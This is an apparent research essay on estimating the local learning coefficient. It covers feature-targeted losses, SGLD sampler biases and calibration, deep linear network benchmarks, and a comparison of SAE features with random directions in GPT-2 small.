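For the first axis, u₂ = 0 and the loss is p². Two weights determine p, but raising w₁ and lowering w₂ can keep their product the same. Only one direction in weight space is therefore constrained, so λ = 1/2. For the second axis, the loss is q² and λ is also 1/2. For any mixture of the two axes, the loss contains both squares. Lin proves that coefficients add up when a loss is the sum of two parts that depend on separate sets of weights, so the mixture has λ = 1.

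This supports Lucius. If each axis is a feature with its own circuit, every mixture scores twice as high as either feature. With a hundred such circuits, a typical random direction would score a hundred times as high. But the independence of the inputs matters. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, a change in one circuit could cancel a change in the other, so the mixture's loss would be the single square (u₁·p + u₂·q)² and its λ would be 1/2, the same as for the features.

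**A deep linear network.** Now suppose that each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, with no other operation, and that every entry of every matrix is free to vary. The activation is W_k⋯W₂·W₁·*x*, where *x* has d₀ entries. The value along u is then a weighted sum of those entries, r·*x*, with

r = W₁ᵀ·s and s = W₂ᵀ⋯W_kᵀ·u.

The vector r, the direction's read-off, lists how strongly each input entry contributes to the value. Suppose the inputs are full-rank, meaning that a weighted sum of their entries is zero on all the data only if every weight is zero. Then the functional loss is zero only if all d₀ entries of r keep their trained values, and it grows like the square of any departure from them.

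If r isn't zero at the trained weights, we can change each of its entries independently by adjusting only the first layer. This is because s isn't zero either, so by changing W₁ we can add any small vector to W₁ᵀ·s. We can therefore choose coordinates on weight space so that d₀ of them describe the change in r and the loss doesn't depend on the rest. The loss behaves like a sum of d₀ squares, so λ = d₀/2.

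The argument applies to any direction u with a nonzero read-off. With ten input entries, λ = 5 whether training produced the direction or someone drew it at random. The result doesn't depend on the number of layers either. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly found that adding a linear layer doesn't meaningfully increase a network's effective number of parameters, because the layer passes variables on without computing anything new from them.

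The network with separate circuits is linear too, yet its axes and mixtures have different coefficients because it has no weights that could carry x₂ into the first activation. If we add such a weight and train it to zero, it must stay at zero to keep the first activation unchanged, which raises the first axis from λ = 1/2 to λ = 1. Adding the corresponding weight for the second activation raises the second axis in the same way, and the features no longer have lower coefficients than the mixtures. Bushnaq and colleagues put a similar condition on their result that the freedom in separate modules adds up. The result holds while the weights connecting the modules stay at zero, and they can't say how much those weights contribute once they vary. Most layers in a language model are densely connected, so other weights in the layer could disturb even a well-isolated circuit.

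### What would make a feature score higher

Both examples are special cases of a general pattern. The slopes of f with respect to each weight, at each input, form a matrix with one row per input and one column per weight. This matrix has the same rank as the Hessian of the functional loss. Its entries are linear functions of u, so a randomly drawn u gives it the highest possible rank with probability one. So whenever λ is half the Hessian's rank, a random direction scores at least as high as any feature. In this regular case, Lucius's expectation holds, except that the two may tie.

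A feature can score higher than a random direction if its loss is flatter than quadratic. Suppose two activations are (1 + w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)·x and (1 + w₁)·x, with all three weights trained to zero. If x has mean square 1, the loss for the first activation is (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)². This loss is below ε in a ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. If we mix in any amount of the second activation, a small change in w₁ can cancel small changes in the other two weights, and λ falls to 1/2. The example is contrived, but it shows that no general theorem can say features never score higher.

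The threshold is another possible cause, as the lookup example showed. With a threshold, different inputs can count for different directions, so the rank argument no longer applies.

In the limit ε → 0, a circuit counts fully towards a direction's coefficient, however small its share in the direction. For the separate circuits with u = (0.995, 0.1), the loss is about 0.99p² + 0.01q², and λ is exactly 1. But if we consider only changes of up to 0.1 in p and q, the second term never exceeds 0.0001. At a tolerance of 0.001, q is then almost unconstrained, and the volume shrinks roughly as it would for λ = 1/2. Bushnaq and colleagues define a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance to describe this dependence, though they consider the choice of tolerance an open problem.

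A random direction in a large layer overlaps slightly with many circuits. Some of the constraints Lucius had in mind may therefore be too weak to notice at the tolerances where people estimate the LLC, so something like Banuel Dabbah's background picture could still be right. That picture would then be a claim about effect sizes in a particular network, which the definition of the LLC doesn't determine. Theory alone gives no reason to expect higher values for learned features, and in the regular case without a threshold it predicts equal or lower ones.

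## Estimating the coefficient by sampling weights

To estimate an LLC from weights sampled near the trained ones, Lau and colleagues proposed the estimator

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L(*w*)] − L(*w*\*)).

Here L is the average loss on n data points. For a feature-targeted LLC, it is the loss built from the feature. E is an average over the local posterior, a probability distribution over weights whose density is proportional to

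exp(−nβ·L(*w*) − (γ/2)·‖*w* − *w*\*‖²).

The first term makes high-loss weights improbable, and the inverse temperature β sets how improbable. Both formulas contain β only in the product nβ, so studies often report nβ as one number. The second term, scaled by the localization strength γ, penalizes distance from the trained weights, which keeps the samples from drifting to another solution.

### Why the average rise gives an exponent

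The estimator follows from the volume formula, although it doesn't measure any volumes. If we leave out the penalty and assume that the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the minimum is proportional to t^λ, then the volume between t and a slightly larger value is proportional to t^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this volume by exp(−nβt), so the rise in loss above the minimum follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. For the loss w⁴, this gives 1/4, whereas counting second derivatives gave 0.

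The same formula gives the tolerance at which an estimate applies, because the loss rises by λ̂/(nβ) on average. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 60 means that the sampled networks' loss is on average 2 higher than the trained network's. In a language model with the usual cross-entropy loss, the right token typically gets about a seventh of its former probability. Such an estimate describes a fairly wide region around the trained weights, and that region may have a different shape from the immediate neighborhood that defines λ.

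Multiplicity can also bias the estimate. Take the loss w₁²·w₂², whose minima form a cross, with both weights between −1 and 1. The true coefficient is 0.5, but even perfect sampling at nβ = 1,000 gives about 0.39. The gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log(nβ).

### Choosing the inverse temperature

At inverse temperature β, the posterior average of n·L(*w*) is about n·L(*w*\*) + λ/β. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which makes this average match the free energy to leading order, a result they adapted from Watanabe. They conjecture that the coefficient is still λ when a penalty keeps the samples local, provided γ meets conditions that they leave to future work.

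Other choices of β also work if we want only λ. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites Watanabe's theorem that β = β₀/log n gives an asymptotically unbiased estimate for any positive constant β₀. A theorem in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) requires of β only that it goes to zero while nβ grows without limit. This theorem is for reinforcement learning, where the loss is a policy's regret, meaning how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Watanabe's results assume that the loss is a negative log-likelihood. Regret isn't one, and feature losses usually aren't either, so the extension is encouraging, though a feature loss might not meet the theorem's other conditions.

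These results describe limits, and in practice people stay far from them. For a million data points, β = 1/log n gives nβ ≈ 72,000, whereas Wang and colleagues used 30 for their attention heads. A large nβ multiplies the gradient, so the sampler needs smaller steps and more of them. It also multiplies any error in L(*w*\*). An error of 0.01 from measuring it on too little data shifts λ̂ by 0.3 at nβ = 30 and by about 720 at nβ = 72,000. Functional and behavioral losses avoid this error because they are exactly zero at the trained weights on every batch.

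### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at *w*\* and repeatedly applies the update

*w* ← *w* + (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L_batch(*w*) + γ·(*w*\* − *w*)] + noise.

The first term in the brackets moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of data. The second pulls them back towards *w*\*, more strongly the farther away they are. The noise is a fresh random number for each weight, with mean 0 and variance ε, the step size. It keeps the weights moving; otherwise they would stay near a minimum, much as in ordinary training. If the steps are small enough, the fraction of time the weights spend in each region is about equal to that region's probability under the local posterior.

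Choosing batches at random adds noise that the local posterior doesn't account for. The ratio of its variance to that of the intended noise is proportional to ε(nβ)². For functional and behavioral losses, this noise is zero at *w*\* because every input's loss is at its minimum there.

An estimate then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the loss and the dataset, and compute L(*w*\*).
2. Choose ε, nβ, γ and the batch size.
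3. Start several independent runs, or chains, at *w*\*.
4. Run each chain for a burn-in period and discard those steps. The chain starts at or near the lowest loss, so including them would make the estimate too low.
5. Keep running, and record the batch loss at every step. These are the draws.
6. Average the draws over all chains, subtract L(*w*\*), and multiply by nβ.
7. Plot each chain's loss against the step number. This plot, the loss trace, should be flat after burn-in and look alike across chains.

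Recording the loss adds almost no computation, because the sampler already computes it for the gradient. A sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. But every direction in activation space has its own loss and hence its own local posterior, so each needs its own chains. With 8 chains of 4,000 steps each per direction, comparing 100 directions takes 3.2 million steps.

No existing theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the right distribution for networks like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and they prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer exceed it. The loss w⁴ shows how such growth can make the chain diverge. Its gradient is 4w³, so once |w| exceeds 1/√(εnβ), a step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. The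 noise could in principle push w that far however small ε is. But with nβ = 1,000 and ε = 0.00001, the threshold is |w| = 10, while typical samples lie around 0.1, so a chain of ordinary length will practically never reach it. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that SGLD and similar samplers can recover known coefficients in practice, and they consider explaining this an open problem.

### What the penalty does to the estimate

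A quadratic loss shows how much the settings matter. Suppose the loss rises by ½hw² along one direction in weight space, where h is the curvature. This direction adds 1/2 to the true λ, whatever the value of h. Under the local posterior, w follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is ½h/(nβh + γ), so the direction contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 only if nβh is much larger than γ. The table gives the contributions at nβ = 1,000 for two quadratic losses and, for comparison, the loss w⁴, which the formula doesn't cover and which needs numerical integration.

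| Loss along the direction | True contribution | Estimate, γ = 100 | Estimate, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½w² (h = 1) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.005w² (h = 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.25 |

With γ = 100, the shallow quadratic direction gets a lower estimate than the w⁴ direction, although its true coefficient is twice as high. At this setting, the estimate does not correctly distinguish a loss that rises gently from one that is flat to second order. Lowering γ to 1 puts the three directions in the right order.

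This matters for features because a feature's loss depends on the scale of its values. Multiplying the values by ten multiplies the squared loss by 100, which takes h from 0.01 to 1. The true λ doesn't change, but at γ = 100 the estimate rises tenfold. Two groups of directions can therefore get different estimates just because one group has larger values.

When γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the contributions add up to nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian. Lau and colleagues note a similar result for averaging the loss over plain Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, so a direction with h = 1 contributes only 0.065. Their estimates could therefore resemble the Hessian trace more than one would expect from the definition of λ. This depends on how many directions have curvatures well above γ/(nβ), which is about 6.7 for their settings.

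### What the step size does

The step size introduces another error. Write p for nβh + γ. On the quadratic loss, each SGLD step multiplies w by (1 − εp/2) and adds the noise. In the long run, the variance of w settles at

(1/p) · 1/(1 − εp/4),

where 1/p is the correct value. The variance, and with it the estimate, is 33% too high at εp = 1. As εp approaches 4 it grows without limit, and beyond that the chain diverges.

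Small steps avoid this inflation but explore shallow directions slowly. After t steps, the variance in a direction has reached about 1 − exp(−εpt) of its final value. Every direction uses the same step size, so the steepest direction limits how fast the chain can explore the shallowest. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100 again, and curvatures from 0.01 to 100, keeping εp at 1 in the steepest direction requires ε ≈ 0.00001. The shallowest direction then needs about 900 steps to reach 63% of its final variance. A strong penalty makes sampling faster but biases the estimate. Lowering γ to 1 would raise the shallowest direction's contribution from 0.045 to 0.45, but that direction would then need about 9,000 steps.

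One remedy is to give each weight its own step size based on the size of its recent gradients, as the optimizer RMSProp does. Elliott and colleagues sampled this way, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that this works over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD.

### Calibration in practice

Researchers rarely know the curvatures in advance, so they choose the settings by trial and error. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of pairs (x, y), where y was a noisy linear function of x. Its coefficients came from a fixed set of M possibilities. They wanted to know whether models that memorized a larger set had higher LLCs.

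They first tried a grid of values for ε and nβ on a few models at several points in training, with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws. For each nβ, they plotted λ̂ against ε and looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as they could to n/log n. They then chose the largest ε, to keep the chains short. The final estimates used longer chains:

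| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| nβ | 30 |
| Step size ε | 0.00005 |
| Localization strength γ | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 1,024 |
| Chains | 8 |
| Burn-in steps per chain | 2,500 |
| Draws per chain | 1,500 |

To check for drift, Carroll and colleagues compared the average of the first 10% of the draws with that of the last 50%. The difference was below 1% of the overall average for 16 of 25 checkpoints, and below 2% for 22. Most chains seemed far from converged on the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the same two averages, but they disregarded it because it reacts to drifts too small to matter in practice. That seems reasonable for most checkpoints, but the chains at the final checkpoints of models with small M had visibly not converged. Too short a burn-in usually makes estimates too low, so the estimates may exaggerate how much the LLC rose with M.

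Applying the quadratic formulas to these settings shows which directions the chains had time to explore:

| Curvature h | Long-run contribution | Share of final variance at step 2,500 | At step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 98% | Over 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 31% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 4% | 6% |

The penalty is too weak here to have much effect on any of the three. The samples stay close to the trained weights along the shallower directions because the chain is short, and a longer chain would give a higher estimate. Real losses aren't exactly quadratic, and the study doesn't report how many directions have such low curvatures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

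A plateau can also occur at the wrong value. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and h = 0.01, a long enough chain gives 0.045, about a tenth of the true value, over a wide range of step sizes. Varying ε tests whether the sampler has reached the local posterior, but testing whether nβ and γ distort the estimate requires varying them as well.

### Replacing the loss with its logarithm

A functional loss L squares the change in a feature's value, so the loss and its gradient can become very large when the weights move. One way to control this is to sample with log(1 + L) in place of L. The gradient of log(1 + L) is ∇L/(1 + L), which is almost the same as ∇L near the trained weights and much smaller than ∇L where L is large.

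The replacement keeps the true λ if L is never negative and is zero at the trained weights. Functional and behavioral losses meet both conditions. The new loss is below ε exactly when L is below e^ε − 1, which is almost ε when ε is small. The low-loss sets are therefore nearly the same, and their volumes shrink with the same λ and multiplicity.

At a finite nβ, however, the estimate can change a lot. Suppose L is a sum of squares with true coefficient λ, and leave out the penalty. The ordinary estimator then gives exactly λ at any nβ. With the logarithm, the posterior density is proportional to (1 + L)^(−nβ), which falls off more slowly at large distances, and the estimate becomes approximately

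nβ · log(nβ/(nβ − λ)).

At nβ = 1,000, a true value of 50 gives an estimate of about 51, but a true value of 500 gives about 693. If the coefficient λ is at least nβ, the density has an infinite integral, and only the penalty keeps the samples from drifting arbitrarily far. At nβ = 30, this would happen to any direction with a coefficient of 30 or more.

A strong penalty can have the opposite effect. If the penalty holds the weights where L is about 10, log(1 + L) is about 2.4, so taking the logarithm lowers the estimate by about three quarters. The logarithm also reduces the influence of scale here, since making L a hundred times larger raises log(1 + L) only to 6.9. When L is much smaller than 1, the logarithm hardly changes it, so the influence of scale remains.

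### Signs of failure

A negative estimate means that the chain reached weights with a lower loss than *w*\*. Either the trained weights weren't at a minimum or the chain moved into a better region. Lau and colleagues say that smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ can help, but smaller steps and shorter chains risk exploring too little, and a larger γ can outweigh the loss. For difficult cases they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering ε and lengthening the chain. Functional and behavioral losses can't fall below their value at *w*\*, so anyone who uses them never gets a negative estimate as a warning.

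A loss trace that is still rising after burn-in suggests that the coefficient has been underestimated. Lau and colleagues warn that the underestimate can be serious even when the rise is slow, since the rise may come from many shallow directions that the chain has only begun to explore. In their experiments with deep linear networks and image classifiers, they discarded the first 90% of every chain.

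Spikes in the trace, exploding gradients and values that overflow to "not a number" usually mean the steps are too large. But steps can be too large without any of these signs. In a small language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD returned plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning. The quadratic formula shows how this can happen. At εp = 1, the trace is flat but the estimate is a third too high.

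Lau and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing a check from a related sampler that accepts or rejects each step based on the step's numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but the acceptance probability can still be computed, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller. Their appendix reverses this adjustment, although it correctly explains what a low acceptance rate means.

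Chains that settle at different levels haven't all sampled the same distribution. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, which Carroll and colleagues also used, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values below about 1.1 or 1.2 usually count as agreement. But all the chains start at *w*\*, so they can agree because none has moved far from it.

Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand from their experiments on image classifiers, where these were too rare to change the curves. In a comparison between features and other directions, removing failed runs could bias the result if runs fail more often for one group, for instance because that group's larger values make the gradients explode.

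## Checking the estimates against known answers

Even after a sampler settles, its estimate may be wrong. To check it, we need networks whose coefficients we already know. Deep linear networks are the closest to modern networks for which mathematicians have found exact values.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network, which multiplies its input by N matrices in turn, can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss has a more complicated shape. A single layer has exactly one setting of the weights that reproduces a given target matrix, but with more layers, we can multiply one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse without changing the output. The weights that reproduce the target therefore form large families, which can cross one another.

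In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among all the perfect solutions. Suppose every layer has width d and the target matrix has rank r, meaning that its outputs span r dimensions. The formula then simplifies to

λ = ½·r·(2d − r) + (d − r)²·(N + 1)/(4N) + c,

where c is a correction between 0 and N/16. The loss w₁²·w₂² is the case d = 1, r = 0 and N = 2. The formula gives 0 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, which matches the area calculation for the cross.

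The table shows the formula's results for a target of rank 20 and layers of width 100. For comparison, it also shows half the Hessian's rank at the most degenerate solution, where λ is lowest.

| Layers | Weights | Half the weights | Half the Hessian's rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,800 | 3,560 |

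Going from one layer to ten multiplies the number of weights by ten but lowers λ. With two or more layers, half the Hessian's rank equals only the first term of the formula. The second term comes from directions in which the loss is flat to second order. Deep linear networks are a demanding test because a method that detects only curvature would miss this second term, which is more than half of λ in the two-layer network.

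Deep linear networks don't contain every kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a result by Lehalleur and Rimányi that λ in these networks always equals half the local codimension, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of perfect solutions. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For the loss w⁴, it is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. Accurate estimates for deep linear networks therefore don't show that a sampler is accurate for losses like w⁴.

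### The benchmark

Before 2024, the evidence that SGLD recovers the true coefficient came from toy models with two weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* tested it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found that the estimates matched the theory. It also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that computes every gradient on the full dataset. On a small ReLU network, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. Nobody knows the true coefficient of that network, so the agreement shows only that using small batches barely changed the estimates.

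Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, released in July 2025 and later revised, tests several samplers and two kinds of solution. For each problem, they choose the number of layers and the width at random. They fill each layer with zeros and ones, placing at most one 1 in any row or column, so the layer passes on some coordinates and blocks the rest.

At a "special" solution, every layer passes on the same r coordinates. These are the most degenerate solutions, and Aoyagi's formula gives their coefficients. At a "generic" solution, each layer passes on its own random selection, so one layer may pass on information that a later one blocks. These solutions are usually less degenerate. Their coefficients come from Lehalleur and Rimányi, who derive λ from the ranks of all the products of consecutive layers.

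Weights of only zeros and ones would be unrealistic, so Hitchcock and Hoogland then apply a random invertible change of basis to the inputs and outputs of every layer. This doesn't affect λ. To keep the sampling numerically stable, they only let each change of basis scale the weights by a factor between about 0.61 and 1.65.

| Test | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Special and generic solutions | 2–5 | 5–50 |
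| Special, 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| Special, 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| Special, 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| Special, 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

The names give the approximate number of weights. The tests of generic solutions cover only small networks because finding each λ requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, and the number of problems grows too quickly.

They compared five samplers. One is plain SGLD. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD give each weight its own step size, and AdamSGLD also averages recent gradients. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum, with friction to slow the weights down, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. They measured accuracy by the relative error, (λ̂ − λ)/λ.

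On the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate on average over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was smaller at 100M than at 10M, and less clear at 100K. Plain SGLD was also accurate on average at some step sizes, but many of its runs at those step sizes diverged.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD mainly because it fails more visibly. When the steps are too large, its loss trace spikes and its estimates jump to many times the maximum possible λ, which is half the number of weights. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without an obvious sign in the trace. On a language model, where nobody knows the true λ, a visible failure is much easier to deal with than a gradual one.

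The small networks complicate this recommendation. Plain SGLD estimated λ well at generic solutions but underestimated it at special ones. Larger steps mostly caused more runs to fail. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated λ at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall at this size.

In these networks, both kinds of error widen the gap between more and less degenerate solutions. If the same happened when comparing features with other directions, the sampler would exaggerate a real difference. We don't know whether the overestimation persists in large networks, because the benchmark can't compute generic coefficients for them.

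The benchmark's settings also differ from those in most interpretability work. Hitchcock and Hoogland used nβ ≈ 72,000 and γ = 1, so the penalty halves a quadratic direction's contribution when its curvature is about 0.000014. With the settings Wang and colleagues used for attention heads, this happens at a curvature of 6.7. The benchmark shows that samplers can recover λ when the penalty is weak compared with the loss, which is a much easier case than most interpretability work.

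### Is the right order enough?

Lucius remarked that LLC estimates seemed at best to rank networks correctly, which counting zero eigenvalues can often do too. He also wrote that some of the estimates were obviously nonsense when he last looked, which he said was some time ago.

The benchmark answers part of this objection. In deep linear networks, well-tuned samplers recover the right order and approximately the right values. Counting eigenvalues doesn't recover the values and can even get the order wrong. For example, at special solutions, a ten-layer network of width 100 with a target of zero has a true coefficient of 2,750, while one of width 60 with a target of rank 30 has a true coefficient of about 1,600. Half the Hessian's rank, which is the estimate from counting eigenvalues, reverses their order, giving 0 for the first and 1,350 for the second.

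Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured each sampler's order preservation rate, which is how often it ranks two networks correctly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better over a wider range of step sizes on the larger networks. Both ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that the values are right.

Many of these pairs are also easy to rank. In the 100M test, Aoyagi's formula puts λ between about 0.26d² and 0.47d², whatever the rank or the number of layers. A network at least 1.36 times as wide as another therefore always has the higher coefficient, and roughly 64% of randomly drawn pairs differ in width by at least that much. Two directions in the same layer of a language model have no such difference in size to make them easy to rank, so Lucius is right here that getting the order correct is a low bar.

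### When researchers tune for stability

In some smaller studies, researchers had no known answer to tune against and chose the settings for numerical stability. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, for example, estimated LLCs for several simple models with chains of up to 2,000 steps.

One of the models multiplies an input with 100 entries by two matrices, with a hidden layer of width r between them. In theory, its local learning coefficient is λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates contained the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². Lakkapragada calls this a clean match. The curve has the right shape, but its linear and quadratic coefficients are about 13% and 14% too small in magnitude, respectively.

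He also fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. The true λ should be half the number of coefficients, but all the estimates were too low, and they fell further when he restricted the inputs to a narrower interval around zero. Two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients, which rules out his suggestion that restricting the interval lowers the true λ by letting different coefficients give the same function.

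More likely, the higher powers barely affected the sampler. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so changing its coefficient by 1 adds less than a millionth to the squared error. With γ = 1, the penalty outweighs such a small effect at any plausible nβ. Lucius complained about a similar problem. The estimates looked orderly enough for someone to explain them as a fact about the model, but they probably reflected the sampler's settings.

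### The gap in the theory

The estimates' success on deep linear networks is an empirical finding, because the gradients of these networks grow too fast for the standard convergence proofs. Most of these proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow like a polynomial of degree 2N − 1, which is 79 for 40 layers.

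Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues, which implies that full-gradient SGLD diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. But that result concerns sampling over the whole weight space, so it needn't affect a chain of ordinary length that starts at a minimum.

A proof might be possible if the weights were confined to a bounded region, but the samplers in the benchmark have no such boundary. Their quadratic penalty only discourages distant weights. Watanabe's theorem for the estimator also assumes a bounded region, so even a perfect sampler would lack an exact guarantee in these experiments. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the main open question is what determines the region that a chain effectively explores. Until someone answers it, there is no proof that accuracy on linear networks carries over to a transformer.

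### Away from a minimum

Every test point in the benchmark is a perfect solution by construction, but researchers who track the LLC through training estimate it at points that usually aren't minima, where the definition doesn't apply. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) calls it surprising that the method works there at all, since one would expect the chains to drift towards lower loss. But with a strong enough penalty, the estimates stayed stable throughout training. The paper speculates that they may be the LLC of a different function, one that has a critical point at the current weights.

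Stable estimates can still be biased. Suppose the loss along one direction is g·w + ½w², where g is the slope that training hasn't removed. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the direction contributes 0.065 to the estimate if g = 0 but only 0.029 if g = 0.1. The slope shifts the sampled weights downhill, which offsets part of the average rise in loss. A larger γ doesn't help, because it reduces both contributions in about the same proportion.

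A steep enough slope makes the estimate negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) raises this possibility for networks trained to satisfy physical equations. But a positive estimate doesn't mean the weights are at a minimum, as the example with g = 0.1 shows.

An experiment by Elliott and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to interpret such estimates without a known value. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a grid. While the agent moved up or left with equal probability, its estimated LLC was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 training runs. After the agent learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimate gradually fell in every run, although the agent's behavior hardly changed. They conclude that the weights came to represent the same policy differently, but the experiment can't rule out that a change in the sampler's error caused the drop.

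Functional and behavioral feature losses avoid the bias from leftover slopes because the trained weights minimize them exactly. The KL-based volume measure in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* also avoids this bias. It needs no localizing penalty and only a few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data.

### Comparing different architectures

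Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates on the weights. But an estimate of λ may change, because SGLD's noise and penalty depend on how we measure distances between weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* tested this by rescaling the weights of ReLU networks in ways that don't affect the output. The estimates stayed the same only when SGLD used suitable step sizes for different weights.

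Two architectures with different numbers of weights aren't related by a change of coordinates, so even their exact coefficients can differ for the same function. For example, the three linear networks of width 100 all compute the same matrix, but λ is 5,000 with one layer and 3,560 with ten.

In a footnote, Lakkapragada reports a similar case, comparing a wide ReLU network, chosen as an example of memorization, with a linear model built from sine waves, which he expected to generalize on the task. The ReLU network had the lower estimated LLC. The wide network may just have many more ways to vary its weights without changing the output, so the lower estimate doesn't show that it learned a simpler function.

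His experiment with autoencoders has the same problem. These networks compress 100 numbers into r and then reconstruct them, and their estimated LLCs rose almost perfectly linearly with r. But r set both the number of dimensions in the data and the width of the narrowest layer, where each extra unit adds 256 weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data's dimension from the effect of the network's size. Comparing features from different layers of a language model would have a similar problem, because later layers have more weights upstream of them.

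### No known values for components or features

All the comparisons with exact coefficients described above use the loss of a whole model, and none tests a refined or feature-targeted estimate against a known value. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated a weight-refined LLC for one attention head in a four-layer transformer. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves through training than plain SGLD and fewer spikes in the loss trace. But nobody knows the true value for that head, so this tests stability, not accuracy.

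Such a comparison would be fairly easy with deep linear networks. If we freeze every layer except one, the loss becomes quadratic in the remaining weights, and λ is r₁r₂/2, where r₁ is the rank of the product of the earlier layers and r₂ is the rank of the product of the later ones. At a special solution of the ten-layer network with width 100 and rank 20, λ is 1,000 for the first layer and 200 for any middle layer. The test would be limited, because a quadratic loss has no higher-order degeneracy.

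For a functional LLC without a threshold, every direction with a nonzero read-off has the same coefficient, half the number of inputs. We could therefore run the sampler on one group of directions with large read-offs and another with small ones. Any systematic difference between the two groups' estimates would be an error. Repeating the test at nβ = 30, and with log(1 + L) in place of L, would show how large that error gets under conditions closer to those in language model studies.

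## Dictionary features against random directions in GPT-2 small

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a dictionary feature, but we can check whether estimates for dictionary features differ from those for random directions. Banuel Dabbah and Boag did this for one layer of the language model GPT-2 small in *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*. Their post is the main direct evidence on whether the LLC can pick out learned features, but it covers only one small model, and they present it as the exploratory phase of a project.

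### Setting up the comparison

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and about 124 million weights. Its heads and MLPs read from and add to a residual stream, which holds 768 numbers for every token. Banuel Dabbah and Boag worked with the residual stream at layer 9. They took the first 500 decoder directions of an existing SAE and 500 random directions for comparison, and scaled all of them to length 1.

Taking the first 500 probably didn't favor any kind of feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) points out that even if two SAEs with different random starting points learned identical features, we would expect them to list them in different orders. Banuel Dabbah and Boag chose SAE features partly because SAE training doesn't involve the network's weights, so a difference in the LLC wouldn't just reflect what the SAE was optimizing.

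The data were 32-token sequences from the Pile, apparently 8,192 (2^13) of them, or about 262,000 tokens. They estimated each variant of the LLC using the method of Lau and colleagues. For each variant, they tried 32 combinations of sampler settings and picked one by hand, looking for estimates that behaved well as sampling went on. They replaced each loss L with log(1 + L) because gradients often exploded, especially for the functional LLC.

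They chose the settings based on how the estimates looked rather than how well the two groups separated, which makes it less likely that they tuned the settings to produce the separation. But the post doesn't list the chosen values or give the results for the other settings. Since a strong penalty or a logarithm can change an estimate severalfold, it would help to know whether the groups separate equally well under other reasonable settings.

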